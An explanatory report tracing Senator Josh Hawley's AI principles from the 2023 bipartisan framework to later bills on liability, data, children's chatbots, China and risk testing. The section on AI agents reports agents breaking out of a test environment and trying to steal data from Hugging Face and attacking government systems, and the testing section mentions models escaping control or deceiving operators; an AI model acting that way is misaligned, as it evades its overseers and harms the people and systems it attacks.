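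Much of the rest of the framework had no counterpart in Hawley's list. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) or identify them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of AI models and harmful incidents, and report on AI's effects on employment.

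The framework would also have given people a right to be told when a company used AI for an important decision about them, such as whether to approve a loan, and to have a human review that decision. The senators wanted Congress to prohibit some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes made without consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

### The September hearing

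Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee discussed the framework with Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia chief scientist William Dally, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Smith praised the framework as a strong step. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. But John Kennedy thought senators were "not nearly ready" to write a good bill and would more likely take "baby steps", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

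In his questions, Hawley pushed for stricter limits than those in the framework he had just signed. Microsoft let children use its Bing chatbot from the age of 13, and he pressed Smith to bar everyone under 18 and to verify ages. "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig," he said. Smith would not commit to a new minimum age. He described a South Korean plan for AI tutors in mathematics, coding and English, and said he did not want to deny an eighth grader help with algebra. The framework's "strict limits" could allow a generative AI tutor for children, which Hawley's June principle would not.

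Hawley also asked Smith to close Microsoft's research centres in China. When Smith said that China brought in only 1.5% of the company's revenue, Hawley replied that Microsoft could therefore afford to leave. Smith argued that foreign companies operating in China were safer storing their data with Microsoft than with a Chinese provider. The June principle could have forced the centres to close, but it is less clear that the framework's limits on transferring technology to China would have covered research done there.

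### Hawley's share of the framework

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship", meaning that they welcomed criticism. It is hard to divide the credit for the framework between them. Axios reported that Hawley had sent his list to colleagues in June, so Blumenthal had probably seen it, but it may not be the source of every idea the two texts share.

Hawley deserves the most credit for the China section. He had been introducing bills on technology transfers since 2019, and Blumenthal's July list of standards included no trade limits. That list did not mention children either, although Blumenthal had worked for nearly four years with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on the harm social media does to them. Both men deserve credit for the right to sue. Blumenthal raised liability first at the May hearing, and Hawley pushed for private lawsuits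 more persistently than anyone else.

Licensing is less clearly Hawley's idea, since he seems to have taken it from the May hearing. The framework's distinction between powerful or risky systems and the rest is also closer to Altman's proposal than to Hawley's. Hawley may have influenced the rules on conflicts of interest, since he had warned in May that companies capture their regulators, but Blumenthal made the same complaint in July. Almost all the transparency rules match ideas from Blumenthal or the witnesses. Russell, for example, had called for an "absolute right to know" whether one is dealing with a machine.

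Blumenthal could probably have written most of the framework without Hawley's list, but he needed a Republican to make it bipartisan. Smith told the senators that "bipartisan" was the most important word in the framework.

### The dispute over licensing

Smith argued that a licence creates accountability because a company cannot release a model until it passes the government's checks. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also supported licensing. Ossoff asked whether the licence would cover training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared a new model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before an airline can fly it. A developer might also have to tell the oversight body when it started and finished training a model, but it would not need permission to begin. Hawley's June wording would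 have applied at a much earlier stage of development.

One worry was that licences would protect large companies from competition. Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models "without huge barriers". Smith's company, Microsoft, was a major investor in OpenAI and could easily afford the cost of getting a licence, but he agreed that licences should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them.

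The framework partly answers this objection by leaving out most small developers. But Smith pointed out that a small model can be dangerous too. He imagined a university researcher publishing a model that did only four things well but could be used to create a new virus. Such a model would not be general-purpose, and the framework does not make clear whether it would count as high-risk. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities, which Altman had preferred in May, would handle this case better than one based on size or generality.

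Techdirt argued that licensing would kill innovation in the United States. Dally argued more specifically that even very large models fit on a USB drive, and that if people could not create them in the United States, they would do so elsewhere. He thought the government could effectively regulate only how people used and deployed models. Smith's deployment licence largely meets this objection, because it could apply to any model on the American market, wherever the developer built it. But it would not stop someone from running a dangerous model on a private computer. Hartzog warned that trying to catch every such case would take unprecedented surveillance.

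Anna Lenhart, the policy fellow who had commented on Hawley's list in June, doubted that a single body could have all the necessary expertise. Smith did not want one body to cover every field. He said that the Food and Drug Administration should still approve drugs, and that every agency should learn to assess AI in its own field. But Bengio saw a need for one agency to coordinate with other countries and update the rules faster than Congress could.

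The value of a licence also depends on the tests behind it. Amodei had said in July that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that without reliable measurements regulation would be a "rubber stamp". Anthropic had worked for months with biosecurity experts to look for biological dangers, while Blumenthal recalled hearing of a company that gave the same job to graduate students. Both companies could say they had tested their models, so a licensing law would also need to set standards for the testers.

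Hartzog, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. He considered audits, assessments and certifications necessary, but called them "half measures" that companies turn into box-ticking, and no substitute for liability when AI causes harm. The framework partly addressed this by combining licences with lawsuits. But he also wanted Congress to ban some uses entirely, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places, whereas the senators had proposed licensing facial recognition.

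Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the idea in 2025 with the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would bar developers of advanced AI from deploying new models until they met the Department of Energy's requirements, according to *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from ARI, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The senators still wanted a check before release, but by an existing department instead of a new oversight body.

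## What became of each principle in later bills?

Blumenthal had wanted a comprehensive bill by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley do not appear to have introduced one. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025) mentions only the framework as the pair's earlier work on AI. From January 2025, Hawley instead pursued the five principles through separate bills, most with a Democratic partner. None had become law by early December 2026.

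| Principle | Bill | Sponsors | Introduced | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | 29 September 2025 | In the Judiciary Committee |
| Right to sue | AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | Announced in September 2026 | Unclear whether formally introduced |
| Personal data | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | 21 July 2025 | In the Judiciary Committee |
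| Children | GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal and 18 others | 28 October 2025 | Approved by the Judiciary Committee, awaiting a Senate vote |
| China | Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Hawley | 29 January 2025 | No action after introduction |
| Licensing | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | In the Commerce Committee |

In August 2026 the bill tracker PolicyRisk still listed the *AI LEAD Act* and the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* as introduced. The wtfvote.us page for the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* showed no action after the Senate sent the bill to committee.

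### Suing AI developers

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley wrote with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let people sue over AI much as they can over a faulty product. Hawley compared AI to a toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). If the toy breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

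The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, settles several questions that Hawley's first principle left open. It covers physical injury, property damage, financial loss, mental anguish and harm to reputation. A developer would be liable if it took too little care over a product's design or warnings, or if the product was not what the developer had promised. It would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken "all possible care".

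A plaintiff who alleged careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Mark Walters offered no such evidence against OpenAI. The bill is less clear about whether a plaintiff claiming strict liability for a design would need the same proof. This matters because few outsiders know enough about a company's training methods to propose better ones.

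The bill also divides liability between the developer and the company that uses the model. The user would be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the model, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. A bank that wrongly turned down a loan because of errors in its own records might therefore escape liability under this bill, though not under lending laws. Foreign developers could not offer their products in the United States until they named an agent there to receive lawsuits.

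The bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which could raise due process and fairness concerns, according to National Law Review. A company might have to pay under standards that did not exist when it released its product. This objection is weaker where state law already allowed a similar suit, as the Florida judge found in the Character.AI case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill responds to a separate concern, that liability will slow innovation, by noting that the bill does not tell companies how to develop their systems. But without such rules, companies have to guess what a court will later consider reasonable.

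Like the June 2023 list, the bill does not mention Section 230. Its definition of AI includes any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions or recommendations, which is broad enough that it could cover a spreadsheet.

### Hacking by AI agents

Hawley's next proposal on liability followed a series of attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. On 30 September 2026 he chaired a hearing on the subject in a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. In the best-known incident, which involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hawley also cited attacks on the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*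 (葉, 2026).

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As 葉 describes it, people who run an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and the developer did not take reasonable precautions. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

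It is unclear whether the senators formally introduced the bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming" on 1 October, but a summary of Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, published the same day, said they had introduced it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state liability law and the FTC's ban on unfair practices could already support civil cases. But he said that a hacking prosecution may require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human criminals. The proposal would make such cases easier by focusing on what the developer should have known. However, Roll Call described the developer's fault as "reckless design", which is harder to prove than simple carelessness. Ohm wanted Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

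### Arbitration and the defence bill

Many companies' terms of service require users to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of in court. The AI LEAD Act would cancel such terms for claims over AI. On 16 November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill, which would stop companies from enforcing arbitration agreements signed before a dispute in cases involving a minor harmed online.

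At a hearing the next day, Hawley complained that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, was using these agreements against victims of sexual exploitation. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, testified that victims have "a right in name only" if companies can force their cases into arbitration and keep them secret. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration was not a measure of its safety record (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

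A narrower right to sue has a better chance of passing soon. Hawley and Durbin wrote a bill that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. By mid-November it was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. The Hawley-Durbin bill covers online platforms, not AI models in general. Another bill would let people sue over AI-generated intimate images made without their consent. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but Mollenkamp reported in November that the House had not taken it up.

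### Personal data and copyrighted works

The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act restores two parts of Hawley's second principle that the September framework had softened. Companies would need "clear, affirmative consent" before using personal data and would face stiff financial penalties for using it without permission. When asking for consent, they would have to name every third party that would get the data.

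The bill relies on private lawsuits, including class actions, to enforce these rules. Blumenthal said people needed their own legal tools and should not depend on "government enforcement alone". The June 2023 list had separate principles for the right to sue and data protection, and did not specify who would enforce the data rules.

Hawley and Blumenthal also extended the bill to copyrighted works, which neither the June list nor the framework had mentioned. The bill would bar developers from training models on a book, song or picture without permission. Shortly before introducing it, Hawley held a hearing on what he called "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". Copyright owners can already sue AI companies, but the companies argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in copyright law. The bill's separate right to sue could let an author avoid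 that argument.

The bill does not solve the problem of getting consent from everyone whose writing is on the public web, such as someone who posted on a forum under a false name 15 years ago. Large companies can buy access to publishers' archives, but a start-up may not be able to afford that. The senators respond that companies should not profit from other people's work and data without asking. That principle is reasonable, but developers would still need a way to get permission.

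### Children and chatbots

The GUARD Act has made the most progress of the bills in the table. It sets a minimum age of 18, which Hawley had left unspecified in June 2023. The limit applies only to AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or other emotional relationships, while the 2023 principle covered all generative AI.

The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would have made companies freeze every existing chatbot account until the user proved their age with a government ID or another reliable method. Typing in a date of birth would not have been enough. Chatbots would have had to disclose that they were not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. The text would also have made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encouraged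 suicide or might draw minors into sexual conversations.

The sponsors pointed to the deaths of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer, 14, killed himself in 2024 after a chatbot told him to "come home", and Adam Raine, 16, killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Hawley told Fox News that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

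The committee narrowed the bill before sending it to the full Senate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had warned that the original could cover nearly every chatbot and search tool. In a post that Techdirt reprinted as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), EFF welcomed the change but still objected to the definition of a companion, which now includes systems that respond to emotional disclosures or have a "persistent identity, persona or character". EFF feared that this might cover a customer service chatbot that sympathises with an angry caller. A reading tutor presented as a cartoon animal might also qualify. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, so a cautious company might exclude minors from much more than the bill requires.

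EFF also objected that adults would have to prove their age through financial records or other links to their real identity, and that parents could not give their children permission. It gave the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. Collecting identity records does put privacy at risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that a breach at a company that checked ages for the chat platform Discord had exposed the IDs of 70,000 users.

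The Cato Institute expected courts to "almost certainly" strike the bill down under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court had rejected limits on children's access to violent video games and parts of the early internet. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* made a similar argument about the bill before the committee changed it. Cato's prediction is too strong, because in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography websites. But most of what a companion chatbot writes is not pornography, and minors have a right to read much of it. The narrower definition and evidence of serious harm to children should help the government defend the law.

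Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, preferred parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. One argument for a ban is that parental controls would do little for a child whose parents do not know about the chatbot. At the committee meeting, Hawley called his bill "common sense" and "targeted", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

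Hawley's most successful AI bill, the GUARD Act, did not originally include his first principle. It gave families no right to sue, and its sponsors presented this as a reason for companies to accept the bill. When asked about the omission, Hawley said that other ways of enforcing the rules were needed and that there was "more to do", according to ArcaMax.

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026, so the full Senate can consider it but does not have to. In August a Senate committee approved four competing bills on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. Those bills conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

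### Separating American and Chinese AI

Hawley introduced his China bill shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model that rivalled OpenAI's and sent American technology shares down. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, and stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. It would also ban American investment in Chinese AI. Hawley returned to the import ban that he and Blumenthal had left out of the framework.

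Gupta and Reddie (2025), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would damage American AI. They pointed out that Chinese engineers had contributed code to PyTorch and NumPy, free software that most American AI developers use. A company could not easily remove that code or even identify all of it. An American researcher who published code online could also break the export ban if a Chinese company downloaded it. They added that the bill defined AI so broadly that it covered all software.

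The ban on joint research would also have a large effect. Gupta and Reddie reported that 19% of American AI publications had a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese publications had an American one. Microsoft, whose president had defended its Chinese research centres to Hawley in 2023, would have to close them or stop their AI work. Gupta and Reddie also doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce the rules.

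Hawley argued that the United States should cut China off from "American ingenuity" and stop subsidising its AI. That is a reason to restrict exports and investment, and the Biden administration had already limited some investment. But it is a poor reason to ban imports of code that American companies get for free. Congress could avoid much of the damage by exempting published research and open-source software, but China would then keep access to a good deal of American work.

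### Testing instead of licensing

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the closest Hawley has come to his fifth principle, but it would not create a licence. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and give the department whatever it needed, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet. If the tests found that a model could help terrorists, the department could report the danger and recommend precautions, but the bill would not let it block the release, which a licensing office could do.

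Developers would have to take part only if they used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. In May 2023, Altman had called computing power the easiest measure for a threshold. This threshold would exempt most start-ups and university projects, although it could still cover someone who substantially modified a very large open model. The department could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

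The tests would look for signs that a model might escape human control, deceive its operators or help a foreign enemy build weapons. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for dealing with AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

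Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gave the department no formal power to regulate AI developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure with heavy fines would amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme" and grow into an active one. It also pointed out that the bill provided no new money. The senators argue in the bill that Congress needs evidence from tests before it can write good rules. The lack of money is a more serious problem, because the department would need experts who could earn far more at the companies they were testing.

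In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and said that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill would only partly address such incidents because it restricts the release of a model outside the company. It would not have stopped OpenAI from running the test its agents escaped from.

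### Hawley, Trump and the new Congress

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the White House while Hawley was promoting these bills, but many of them did not want new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". On 29 September 2026, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

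At the hearing on AI agents the next day, Republicans Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa emphasised competition with China. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and their ranking member on the panel, Andy Kim of New Jersey, said voluntary commitments were not enough. Hawley was closer to Kim than to most of his own party. Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* reported that he also opposed efforts to block state AI laws and described him as a possible presidential candidate in 2028.

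Even supporters of regulation expected little before the midterm elections. In *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as saying that Congress never acted until it had a "holy heck moment". John Kennedy, who had predicted "baby steps" in 2023, told Everett and Gold (2026) for *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them.

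Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any of these bills not passed by then will expire, and Hawley will lose the chairs of the two subcommittees he used for his autumn hearings. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor, but Blumenthal and Murphy remain in the Senate.

The new majority may be more willing to hold votes, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The GUARD Act is probably the easiest to pass. It already has Republican support, and Hawley said in March 2026 that there was "a lot to work with" on children's safety in the White House's recommendations for AI law.
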